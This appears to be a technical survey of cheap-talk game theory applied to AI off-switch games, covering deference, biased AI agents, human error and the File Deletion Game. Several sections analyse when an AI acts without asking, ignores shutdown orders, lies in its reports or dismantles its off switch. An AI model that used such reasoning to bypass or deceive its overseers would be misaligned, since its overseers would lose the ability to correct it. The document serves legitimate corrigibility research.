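Ottaviani finds that delegation still beats cheap talk whenever the talk is informative, even if the robot's reading is sometimes pure noise. But Garfagnini and colleagues cite a result by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty that either can be better, even when the bias is small, if the sender sees only one of two relevant facts.

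Garfagnini and colleagues also study a principal with a signal of her own, as in the off-switch games where the human has private information. She can hand the decision to the agent after seeing her signal, and does so only when it is inconclusive. Cheap talk with two messages does as well as this, and cheap talk with three does better. All three beat a rule under which the project goes ahead only if both parties vote for it without discussion. Under that rule, the agent knows that his vote counts whenever the principal votes yes, including when her evidence is very strong, so he votes yes too easily. He is more careful when giving advice because he knows it counts only when her evidence is middling.

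People do not always delegate when the theory predicts they will. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers chose among three projects and only the workers knew which was best. Managers' and workers' interests coincided completely in three of the four states and were opposed in the fourth. The experiment varied the probability of the fourth state, which changed how often interests conflicted but not how strongly. Managers often kept the decision, and their choice between talk and delegation showed no significant steady relationship with how well interests were aligned. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted it when they did not, which made talk more informative than the pure-strategy equilibria predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest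 share of managers who take messages at face value could be enough to sustain this.

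## 2002 to 2023: cases where an arbitrarily small difference ruins communication

Small differences in payoffs can prevent convergence if the payoffs have a kink at the ideal action. If the parties are unsure of the bias, their beliefs about each other can also prevent convergence, even when their payoffs are almost identical.

Spector, who proved the first convergence theorem, also found an early exception. *Failure of communication despite close preferences* (2002) shows that in a particular class of cheap-talk games, communication may fail even when preferences are very close. Dilmé later worked out what else the parties' payoffs must have in common, besides being close, for communication to succeed when the parties already want the same action in every state.

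### The same target, but different costs of missing it

Suppose the robot and the operator both want the arm to run at the best speed, t, so the bias is zero. The operator loses one point per unit of error in either direction. The robot loses one point per unit when the arm is too slow but only κ < 1 points per unit when it is too fast, perhaps because its designers worried more about slow picking than about wear on the motor.

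This is a special case of the example in Dilmé's 2018 working paper, where the sender and receiver may each weigh errors on the high side differently from errors on the low side. In that example, κ is the sender's ratio of the first weight to the second, divided by the receiver's ratio.

When a message leaves an interval of states open, the operator sets the midpoint, because half of the states then lie on each side. Consider a border between an interval of length L and the next one up, of length L′. A robot whose state is on the border can get a speed that is L/2 too slow or one that is L′/2 too fast. It must be indifferent between them, so

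L/2 = κL′/2, and therefore L′ = L/κ.

At κ = 0.5, each interval is twice as long as the one below it. With two intervals, the lengths are 1/3 and 2/3, and with three they are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals, N, and one with infinitely many intervals that get shorter towards 0. But the top interval has length (1 − κ)/(1 − κ^N), which is always at least 1 − κ. It covers at least a tenth of the range at κ = 0.9 and at least half at κ = 0.5, however many messages the robot uses.

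The operator's average error without any information is 1/4. With infinitely many intervals, it falls to (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) of that, or about 5 per cent at κ = 0.9 and a third at κ = 0.5.

A planner limited to N messages would use equal intervals, and both parties would agree that this was the best code. But they disagree about the speed the operator should set after each message. If she knows only that t is between 0 and 0.5, she sets the speed to 0.25, but at κ = 0.5 the robot would prefer 0.33, to guard against running too slowly. If they tried to use two equal intervals, the robot would report "high" whenever t was above 0.417, instead of only when it was above 0.5.

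Full revelation avoids this disagreement because it leaves no uncertainty about t, so it is still an equilibrium at zero bias. But unlike in the uniform–quadratic model, no equilibrium with intervals comes close to full revelation.

### What a little noise or bias does

Now suppose that the robot's sensor gives a reading within 0.001 of the best speed, with every error in that range equally likely. The operator would choose the speed in the reading. At κ = 0.5, the robot's preferred speed is about 0.00033 higher, because it prefers to err on the fast side. They would still agree if they knew the best speed, but their choices differ slightly given any reading. This difference rules out exact reports for the same reason that a small bias does. Dilmé proves that as the noise shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach the interval equilibria of the noiseless game rather than full revelation.

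A small bias can have the same effect. In another of Dilmé's examples, the sender's ideal action is slightly higher than the receiver's, in proportion to the state. For instance, the robot might want the arm to run 1 per cent faster than the best speed. There is still one equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, and Dilmé's formula for its borders gives the length of the top interval:

| Robot's bias, as a share of the best speed | κ = 1 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.5 |
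|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.503 |
| 0.01% | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.500 |
| Limit as the bias vanishes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first column shows that if both parties weigh errors in the same way, a kink in the payoffs does not stop the top interval from shrinking as the bias falls. The interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the bias, as it does with squared losses. In the last column, dividing the bias by 100 barely shortens the top interval.

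A bias in the opposite direction can help, because it offsets the robot's preference for erring on the fast side. If κ is 0.5 and the robot wants the arm to run 1/60 slower than the best speed in every state, the parties can use ten equal intervals, and the speed is never wrong by more than 0.05. With an upward bias of the same size, the top interval would cover more than half the range. As the downward bias shrinks toward zero, the number of equal intervals can grow without limit. Whether communication approaches full revelation as the bias goes to zero can therefore depend on the direction of the bias. Noise cannot help in this way in this example, because the disagreement it creates is always in the same direction as the one created by the robot's unequal weights.

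These failures occur at zero bias, but not at a common payoff. Zero bias means that the parties share an ideal action in every state, while a common payoff also requires them to agree on how bad each mistake is, which makes κ equal to 1. In the example in the table, the top interval shrinks to zero if κ approaches 1 while the bias vanishes. To bring a robot close to the common-payoff case, a developer would therefore have to match the operator's attitude to errors as well as her target.

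Delegating the choice of speed to the robot removes most of the problem. At zero bias, the robot always chooses t, whatever κ is. With a bias of 1 per cent and κ = 0.5, the average error is about 0.005 if the robot decides and 0.089 if the operator decides after hearing the robot's report.

### Why smooth payoffs escape

In both kinds of game, a vague message creates disagreement about what to do. The outcome depends on how fast this disagreement shrinks as the message becomes more precise.

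With linear losses, the robot and the operator disagree by a fixed fraction of the interval's length, however short the interval is. At κ = 0.5, the robot prefers a speed two thirds of the way up any interval and the operator prefers one halfway up, so they differ by a sixth of its length. If the first interval is about 0.001 long, just ten intervals cover the whole range, and the last covers half of it.

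A smooth payoff is almost symmetric near its peak, even if it is lopsided further away. The disagreement from unequal attitudes to large errors therefore shrinks with the square of the interval's length. The neighbour of an interval of length 0.01 differs in length by on the order of 0.0001, instead of being 0.02 long. As in the convergence argument for small biases, these differences add up to little across the range.

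Noise in the robot's sensor also rounds off the kink, because the robot averages its payoff over the states that a reading leaves possible. This does not restore communication, because the rounded part is only as wide as the noise. At κ = 0.5, intervals within that part grow by at least four thirds of the largest sensor error at each step, so they soon become wider than the rounded part and then double at each step. The convergence theorems do not apply because the payoffs become more sharply peaked as the noise shrinks.

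Dilmé (2023), in *Communication between unbiased agents*, gives the exact condition for parties who agree on the best action but whose payoffs need not be smooth. As the number of messages grows, communication converges to full information if and only if the two have the same relative preference for avoiding small errors upward or downward. The 2018 paper had shown that a difference at a single interior state is enough to put a floor under the longest interval. (It states this bound for the shortest interval, but its proof concerns the longest.)

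Such differences can arise from ordinary costs. In one of the paper's applications, two managers share a firm's profits equally. One estimates demand, and the other chooses how much to produce and bears an extra cost of effort for each unit. Both want production to equal demand, but overproduction is worse for the manager who does the work. Suppose that each unit sells for 1, materials cost 0.50 and the extra effort costs 0.05. Then κ is 2/3, so if the estimates contain any noise, the message for high demand must cover roughly a third of the possible levels of demand. Dilmé concludes that firms should align their managers' attitudes to different kinds of mistakes as well as their objectives.

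### A bias that is small but not known

The second kind of failure can occur with ordinary squared losses. *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication* (Miura and Yamashita, 2018) assumes that the sender's bias lies between −ε and ε and that this is common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The sender knows the exact bias, but the receiver may be wrong about it, the sender may be wrong about what the receiver believes, and each may be wrong about the other's beliefs at any further level.

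Miura and Yamashita illustrate the problem with a letter of recommendation. A recommender who expects employers to discount praise writes "extremely good" to convey "very good". An employer who suspects exaggeration discounts the letter, and recommenders who expect this discount have more reason to exaggerate.

Their main theorem considers equilibria in which the parties use full revelation whenever they commonly believe that the bias is zero. For every ε above zero, however small, there are beliefs under which at least one such equilibrium exists and any action may follow any state in every such equilibrium. States and actions can be any number, so there is no limit to how wrong the receiver's action can be.

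The proof builds up beliefs in levels. At level 0, both parties believe that the bias is zero, so the robot reports the best speed, t, and the operator sets the speed she hears. A level-1 robot may be biased, but it thinks that it faces a level-0 operator. If its bias is 0.01, it reports t + 0.01, expecting her to take this literally. A level-1 operator expects that exaggeration and subtracts 0.01. A level-2 robot expects the discount and exaggerates by 0.02 to get the speed it wants. If each party supposes the largest upward bias at every level, the pattern continues:

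| Level | Robot's report | Speed the operator sets after hearing m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | m |
| 1 | t + 0.01 | m − 0.01 |
| 2 | t + 0.02 | m − 0.02 |
| 50 | t + 0.50 | m − 0.50 |

When a robot and an operator are both at level 50, her discount exactly cancels its exaggeration, but large errors occur when their levels differ. If an honest level-0 robot meets a level-50 operator, the arm runs 0.50 too slowly even though the robot has no bias. Suspicion of a downward bias makes the arm run too fast instead, and higher levels lead to larger errors.

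Unlike in babbling, every operator adjusts the speed one for one with the report and is confident that she understands it. If both parties knew that the bias was 0.01, the ordinary interval equilibrium would be available, with its small loss. The failure therefore comes from beliefs about payoffs, although the exaggeration starts only if a difference in payoffs is possible.

### How likely are such mistakes?

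The main theorem establishes which actions are possible, but not how probable they are. The levels also require the parties to be certain of things that are false. In economists' terms, the parties lack a common prior, a single probability distribution from which both derive their beliefs.

Miura and Yamashita obtain a weaker result with a common prior. Suppose ε is 0.1. The robot is biased with probability 0.9, in which case its bias is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. A biased robot nearly always faces an operator who knows its bias, but with an overall probability of 0.001 it meets one who is 99 per cent sure the bias is zero and takes reports literally. In the equilibrium they construct, the robot exaggerates by 900 times its bias. Informed operators correct for this exactly, while the few who take reports literally set speeds that are wrong by as much as 90. The operator's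 expected squared error is 2.7.

The arithmetic is the same as in Ottaviani's model, where a fraction q of operators are literal and the robot exaggerates by b/q. A biased robot here has a 1 in 900 chance of facing a literal operator. Miura and Yamashita make that chance shrink faster than the bias, so the loss grows as ε falls. At ε = 0.01, the largest error is 9,900 and the expected squared error is about 33.

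This example is more limited than the main theorem. The beliefs change with ε, and Miura and Yamashita do not show that every comparable equilibrium is this bad. They also treat all numbers on an endless scale as equally likely, which no proper probability distribution allows. The endless scale affects how large the loss can be. On a scale from 0 to 1, a squared error cannot exceed 1, so mismatches with a probability of 0.001 could add at most 0.001 to the expected loss. Miura and Yamashita report that a slightly weaker version of their main theorem holds on a bounded scale.

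They trace the unlimited errors to two kinds of disagreement occurring together. They call these divergent interpretation, where different receivers draw different conclusions from the same message, and divergent prediction, where different senders expect different reactions to the same message. If either is absent, the set of actions that can follow a given state is bounded. For well-behaved distributions of states, the average spread of those actions also goes to zero as ε does, excluding extreme states with arbitrarily small probability.

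If all senders expect the same reaction to each message, a sender's choice depends only on the action it wants, which is within ε of the best one for the receiver. The sender's beliefs about beliefs no longer matter. A bias of unknown size or direction does not change this if both parties share one distribution for the state and the bias and have no further doubts about each other's beliefs. But a small spread does not guarantee good communication, because under babbling the same action follows every state and the spread is zero.

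### Coarser messages limit the damage

Miura and Yamashita leave open whether the same thing happens if the parties start from an equilibrium other than full revelation. We can check this in the uniform–quadratic model using their levels of belief, and coarse messages turn out to be much more robust.

Suppose level-0 parties use two messages, with the border at 0.5 and speeds of 0.25 and 0.75. A level-1 robot with a bias of 0.01 moves the border to 0.49. An operator who expects this lowers both speeds by 0.005, and a level-2 robot with the same bias moves the border to 0.485. Each further move is half the previous one, so the border never falls below 0.48. With exact reports, each level adds its own adjustment to the whole of the previous one.

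With N messages, no border moves by more than N²ε/2, provided that N is small enough for the intervals to stay in order. At ε = 0.01, three messages keep the speed within 0.25 of the right one for any pairing of robot and operator levels. At ε = 0.001, six messages keep it within 0.12. If N grows as ε shrinks, but more slowly than the cube root of 1/ε, the worst error goes to zero. Under these beliefs, the parties can still approach full information as the bias vanishes, as long as they do not require exact reports.

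### Doubts about language instead of motives

Beliefs about beliefs harm communication much less when the parties have a common payoff and are unsure only about each other's vocabulary. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, study a sender who may lack some messages and a receiver who may not know which ones. The sender may also be unsure whether the receiver knows which messages are missing, and so on.

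They prove that if the receiver's best guess about the sender's vocabulary is almost always right, the best equilibrium is almost as good on average as if the vocabulary were common knowledge. The proof uses the planner's argument from common-payoff games. The sender uses the best code for the messages it has, and the receiver responds as if her best guess were right. Their strategies fail to match only when she guesses wrong, which becomes arbitrarily rare. These strategies need not be an equilibrium, but the pair of strategies with the highest common payoff is one, and it does at least as well.

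Communication can still be imperfect in particular cases. In one of Blume and Board's examples, the sender usually has two messages but sometimes only one. The best border between "low" and "high" is 0.5, but the sender uses about 0.51 even when the receiver knows that the sender knows that the receiver knows both messages are available.

In another example, a customer in a hardware shop may or may not know the phrase "bow saw", and the clerk may or may not know that she does. In the best equilibrium, their average payoff stays at 8.33 instead of 8.67 however many levels of such knowledge they have, short of common knowledge. The expected loss is negligible because they are very unlikely to have many levels of knowledge.

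*Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018) shows that the sender and receiver may be unable to get the best outcome in every case, even when both know there are enough messages to convey everything relevant. They can if the sender has many messages relative to the number of situations it thinks the receiver might think it is in. Weaker conditions are enough if only average payoffs are considered. Miura and Yamashita contrast their theorem with Blume's finding that sufficiently small uncertainty about language has a negligible effect.

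The two results differ partly because Blume's parties have identical payoffs, so neither has a reason to exaggerate. They also differ because Blume asks what the parties can achieve in a suitable equilibrium, while Miura and Yamashita fix how the parties communicate when they commonly believe that the bias is zero, and then work out what everyone else must do.

Blume and Board show that doubts about vocabulary can destroy communication when interests conflict. In their example, the sender learns whether conditions are good or bad and sends a message, and then both players choose a risky or a safe action. In good conditions, they get 3 each if both take the risk and 1 each if both play safe. A player who takes the risk alone loses 10, while the other gets 2. In bad conditions, playing safe is always better, and each player gets 1 if both do it. If it is common knowledge that the sender has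 two messages, the sender can report the conditions, and each player gets 2 on average when good and bad conditions are equally likely.

Now suppose the sender may have only one message. A receiver who cannot tell whether the message was deliberate plays safe. A sender who thinks it probably faces such a receiver also plays safe, but in good conditions it still wants the receiver to take the risk, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. Its encouragement is therefore not credible, and receivers who know slightly more play safe too. The argument repeats at every level, so both players always play safe and get 1, even if the receiver almost always knows which messages the sender has. The conflict of interest is large, since the sender can gain 1 by leading the receiver into a loss of 10. With a common payoff, the sender would share that loss and have no reason to mislead her.

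## From 2016: how much bias the original off-switch result tolerates

In the original off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human knows what the action is worth, so the robot doesn't need to report anything to her and only has to wait for her decision. Let u be the action's value to both of them, and let being switched off be worth 0.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. An AI assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and believes the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks, Alice agrees when the booking is worth more than 0 to her and refuses otherwise. She agrees in 60 per cent of cases, and the booking is worth 30 on average in those cases, so asking has an expected value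 of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

In general, a rational human allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting yields the larger of u and 0. Without asking, the robot gets E[u], the average of u under its current belief, if it acts, and 0 if it switches itself off. The gain from waiting is the difference between these:

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

The gain can never be negative, because max(u, 0) is always at least u and at least 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either alternative. When E[u] is positive, the gain equals the expected harm the human prevents. In the hotel example, that is a 40 per cent chance of an average harm of 20, or 8. Even a confident robot gains something. If the assistant believes the value lies between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40.

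The result assumes that the robot's payoff is exactly the human's. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an AI to optimise a human's utility at all is a difficult open problem. It therefore matters how far the robot's payoff can differ from the human's before the robot stops waiting.

### The largest bonus at which the robot still waits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not give their robot a bias, so the calculation here is an extension of their game and not a published result. Suppose the robot receives u + δ whenever the action goes through, with or without the human's permission. If she would allow the action, the robot collects the bonus δ either way. If she would stop it, waiting saves the robot from sharing a harm of −u but costs it the bonus. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting if and only if

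E[−u | u < 0] ≥ δ.

The left side is the average harm of the actions the human would stop. In the hotel example it is 20, so the assistant asks first if its commission is below 20. The more confident assistant asks first if its commission is below 5. A robot biased towards shutdown loses δ whenever the action goes through. It waits if the average benefit of the actions the human would allow is at least δ, and otherwise switches itself off.

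The condition does not depend on the probability that the human would stop the action. Suppose that the warehouse operator can see the bracket and the robot cannot. If a falling stack means a loss of 840, the robot asks at any bonus below 840, even if it puts the chance of a failing bracket at one in a thousand. Making a veto less likely reduces the expected benefit of asking and the expected loss of the bonus in the same proportion.

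With a normal belief, certainty does reduce the tolerance. If the belief has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average harm below zero is σφ(μ/σ)/Φ(−μ/σ) − μ, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that u is negative. For a robot inclined to act, or undecided, this gives:

| Mean of belief | Chance the human would stop the action | Gain from waiting with no bonus | Largest tolerated bonus |
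|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40σ | 0.80σ |
| σ | 16% | 0.083σ | 0.53σ |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.0085σ | 0.37σ |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.00038σ | 0.28σ |

From the first row to the last, the gain from waiting falls about a thousandfold, while the tolerated bonus falls by less than two thirds. A robot can therefore tolerate a sizeable bias even when it has very little to gain from deferring.

### Bias and uncertainty shrinking together

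When the mean μ is positive and σ is much smaller than μ, the largest tolerated bonus is close to σ²/μ. For an action with an expected value of 1, that bonus is about 0.19 if σ is 0.5, but about 0.0098 if σ is 0.1. A robot with a bonus of 0.02 therefore waits when σ is 0.5 and acts alone when σ is 0.1.

The robot's behavior in the limit therefore depends on the order in which the bonus and its uncertainty go to zero. The robot ends up deferring if the bonus shrinks while its uncertainty stays fixed, but acting alone if it becomes certain while the bonus stays fixed. If both shrink together, the outcome depends on whether δ stays below roughly σ²/μ. When both are exactly zero, the robot knows what the human will decide and is indifferent between asking and acting.

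The human's expected loss is better behaved than the robot's deference. The loss is zero as long as the robot waits. Once the robot acts alone, the loss is the chance that she would have stopped the action times the average harm of such actions. But the robot acts alone only if that average harm is at most δ, so the loss is at most δ times the chance of a veto, and it vanishes with the bias however fast the uncertainty shrinks. This calculation assumes the robot's belief is correct, though, and a human wants an off switch largely for the cases in which that belief is wrong.

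Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a version of the game with noisy information and found that the robot's value to the human was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer might make the robot more uncertain than that to make deference more robust, but the excess uncertainty reduced the robot's value, and reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The tolerance also depends on the human's verdict revealing little. From "stop," the robot learns only that u is negative, and it obeys because the average harm across all such cases exceeds its bonus. If Alice told the confident assistant that a booking would be worth exactly −1 to her, it would want to book anyway for a commission of 2. Similarly, if the robot can find out u without her, even the smallest bonus ends its deference, as it did for the fully informed robot described earlier. Hadfield-Menell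 and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such sources as a further condition for deference. With no bonus, the robot gains nothing by learning u elsewhere instead of waiting for a rational human.

### A human who makes mistakes

The rational human is the assumption that later work has questioned most. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about u and any rate of human error. They represent a fallible human as a rational one who, by chance, sometimes has her preferences reversed. The robot's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting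 if the harm she prevents by stopping bad actions exceeds the benefit she forgoes by stopping good ones. (The theorem as printed uses the chance that she stops a bad action where it needs the chance that she lets one through, but the last line of the proof is correct.)

Alice undermines the assistant's deference more by being slightly too cautious than by approving nearly everything. For the confident assistant, the expected harm she can prevent is at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while the expected value of the good bookings she could mistakenly refuse is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she never approves a bad hotel but refuses more than 1.2 per cent of good ones, the assistant stops asking. If she never refuses a good hotel, the assistant gains by asking even when she approves 99 per cent of the bad ones.

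Benavoli and colleagues object that an irrational human who minimises her own utility is artificial, and that the robot in this model never learns her preferences from her behaviour. Wängberg and colleagues defend the irrational human by arguing that with only two options, any irrationality amounts to some probability of picking the worse one. They are right, but their five numbers are enough only if she is as likely to err when the stakes are high as when they are low. People probably make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal and mistakes matter least.

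Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already modelled such a person. Their "noisily rational" human allows an action of value u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's belief about u is normal with positive mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats acting exactly when β is below σ²/(2μ), a threshold the paper does not give. At the threshold, the values of the actions the human stops are spread symmetrically around zero. Those actions are therefore worth nothing on average, and the robot would do just as well to act without waiting.

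| Mean of belief | Tolerated error rate if she errs equally at all stakes | Tolerated error rate if she is noisily rational |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 7.1% | 16% |
| 2σ | 0.42% | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.013% | 0.13% |

Either way, the robot stops deferring at a small human error rate if it is confident, but only at a large one if it is unsure. When its estimate of the action's value has a mean of zero, it does at least as well by asking unless the human is wrong more often than right. The paper's example of a confident robot is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

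Some apparent errors arise because a human must choose between options she cannot compare, not because she is careless. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that she will look irrational to the robot because she may choose differently on different occasions.

### Neth's misleading signals

Neth makes the same point about confidence using an answer that may be wrong. The assistant may mishear Alice, or she may lie or deceive herself, so with probability ε the answer it receives is the opposite of what she prefers. For the confident assistant, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking outright is worth 40, so asking is worse once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. For the less confident assistant, whose range is −40 to 60, the limit is about 31 per cent.

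Neth answers the complaint that even a 1 per cent error rate is pessimistic by arguing that, for any rate above zero, some robot is confident enough to ignore the human. But any robot that strictly gains from asking a perfectly reliable human tolerates some error. Neth's result therefore rules out a guarantee that all robots will defer, but it does not mean that the slightest error stops a particular robot from deferring.

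Human error also reduces how much bias the result tolerates. When the human can make mistakes, the assistant waits only if the average harm of the actions she stops, including those she stops by mistake, is at least δ. If Alice's answers are wrong 1 per cent of the time, the largest commission at which the confident assistant still asks falls from 5 to 0.83. For the less confident assistant, it falls only from 20 to about 19.

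The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. Neth raises the objection that a robot facing an unreliable human is right not to defer, and grants that the robot's choice looks reasonable if its prior belief is reasonable. But specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard as specifying the preferences themselves. Making the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers would not help much either, because an AI with so poor a model of people would do badly at many real tasks.

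Neth also questions whether robots will always want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to know. In some situations, so can an expected-utility maximiser that sees any chance, however small, that it will update wrongly. Neth adds that correct updating is computationally intractable in general, so a robot has good reason to doubt that it will do it correctly.

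### When asking costs something

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relax three assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that her feedback is free. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the shared-payoff framework behind the game, and corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction.)

They note that a robot that asks permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless. If every question lowers both parties' payoffs by c, a robot inclined to act asks only when the expected harm the human would prevent is at least c. The confident hotel assistant asks only if c is at most 0.5, and a robot whose belief is normal with a mean of 2σ asks only if c is at most 0.0085σ. This time the probability of a veto matters, because the robot loses c even when she agrees. A small c is therefore enough to stop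 a confident robot from asking, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that any positive c stops one that is certain. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy human choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred.

Deference can fail even with an exactly common payoff, though, if asking lowers that payoff. A planner acting for both parties would then also skip the question, so the loss from asking is not a bias.

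Repetition has a similar effect. In Freedman and Gleave's example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot can choose between an action worth −1 and one worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut down. Shutting down would forfeit 99 rounds of possible benefit, so the robot instead does nothing for the rest of that round and then proposes the other action. If the human can also answer "wait", the conflict disappears, because she can save the shutdown command for when she means it.

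Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, realistic changes break strict deference, but the result may "fail gracefully". When their robots disobey, they typically pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the robot knows exactly how the human errs, and that a wrong model of the human is the greater danger.

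### A robot that is wrong about the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot with a programming error that it does not know about. In the example, a plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, who knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the robot has a sign error, which makes it evaluate the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with that error expects to benefit in either case, so it ignores any order to stop. The harmful plan and the error occur together 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since the human can gain at most 2 in the other cases, she would do better not to use the robot.

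This is a large, though unlikely, departure from a common payoff, since the robot misjudges the bad outcome by 104 points. With an error of 40, it would still have expected a loss of 10 and obeyed. Carey's example is therefore consistent with the robot deferring when the bias is small. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the reward function and the prior being right. Gleave replies in the discussion of the 2022 post that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others, and that the designers of the framework never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

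Carey's own remedy is a small, separately verified module that forces the robot to stop on command. This lets the human secure an expected payoff of 0.9 in the example, but only if the robot cannot avoid the states in which the button works. Carey also tries giving the robot a reward on shutdown equal to what it would have expected from continuing. The robot is then indifferent to the button, so the slightest incentive decides whether it shuts down. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids shutdown if dismantling the button yields a few useful spare parts.

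## From 2024: off-switch games with private information and messages

Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, an AI that checks code its user cannot read has something to report. The user then has to worry about whether the AI tells her the truth and whether it waits for her answer.

Garber and colleagues' game covers this case. Chance picks a state, and the human and the AI each receive an observation that may depend on it. In the version with messages, each then sends the other one message at the same time. After that, the AI acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's verdict, as in the original game. Both receive the same payoff, which depends only on the state and whether the action goes through. Waiting and talking therefore don't themselves reduce the payoff, and it makes no difference who made the decision.

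The central result covers cases where one party's observation is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing about the state to what the other party already observes. If the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits, because the human can decide at least as well as the AI could. The original game is an example of this case. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits. In both cases, the better-informed party does not have to know the whole state.

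An AI with enough messages to report exactly what it saw can always defer, because the human then knows everything it knows. But the result guarantees only that some optimal pair has full deference. If the human has enough messages to report her observation instead, another optimal pair has no deference. The messages are cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense, but the bias is zero by assumption, so neither side has a reason to lie.

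### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues' main example has four states. A user asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code for the job is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code does not run, the payoff is 0, and otherwise it is:

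| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one just fails to delete the files.

Suppose there are no messages and the AI always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. Their expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

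The AI and its user do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When the AI waits, the user still stops the code on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, but legacy code now also runs on 1.0, where it is worth 3. Their expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and this is the only optimal pair of strategies without messages. The AI therefore acts without asking the user half the time, even though it is rational and shares her payoff.

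With two messages, the AI can report the type of code and wait. The user runs the code only if it matches her version, and the payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible. She could also announce her version and leave the decision to the AI, which gives the same payoff.

### A bonus for running the code

Garber and colleagues give their AI no bias, so the following calculation is an extension of their example and not a published result. Suppose the AI also receives a payoff bonus δ whenever the code runs, whoever decides to run it. The user expects honest reports and runs only matching code. The AI's expected payoffs are then:

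| AI sees | Report truthfully and wait | Lie and wait | Run the code unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | (3 + δ)/2 | (−1 + δ)/2 | 1 + δ |
| Modern code | (5 + δ)/2 | (−5 + δ)/2 | δ |

With legacy code, waiting is at least as good as acting alone as long as δ is at most 1, and with modern code as long as δ is at most 5. Each limit is the average harm the user would prevent in that case, so the original game's tolerance condition applies to each observation separately.

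For any bonus up to 1, the AI and the user agree about what to do in all four states. Honesty and deference therefore remain an exact equilibrium and the user's payoff stays at 2, so a bias near zero changes nothing. When the bonus is between 1 and 5, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits with modern code, and the user gets 7/4. Above 5, the AI runs everything, and the user gets 1/2.

When the two versions are equally likely, the AI never gains by lying, however large its bonus, because either report gets the code run on one version and the bonus adds the same amount to both. If 90 per cent of users had version 2.0, an AI with legacy code would prefer to call it modern once its bonus exceeded 1.5. But at any bonus above 1 it would already prefer to run the code without asking, so the lie matters only if engineers have removed the AI's ability to bypass the user.

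The AI's behavior also depends on what earns the bonus. If the AI received δ for acting without asking, rather than for running the code, it would bypass the user on legacy code once δ exceeded 1/2. A bonus for running the code gives it less reason to bypass the user, because it also receives that bonus half the time when it waits.

### Worse equilibria with the same payoffs

At zero bias, the AI may still not defer, even when it has enough messages to report everything. Suppose the user ignores its messages and treats any request for approval as a sign of modern code. An AI with legacy code then gets 1 by running it and −1/2 by waiting, so it runs it. An AI with modern code gets 5/2 by waiting and 0 by acting alone, so it waits. Requests therefore come only with modern code, as the user assumed, and neither party gains by changing strategy. Their payoff is 7/4, the same as without messages.

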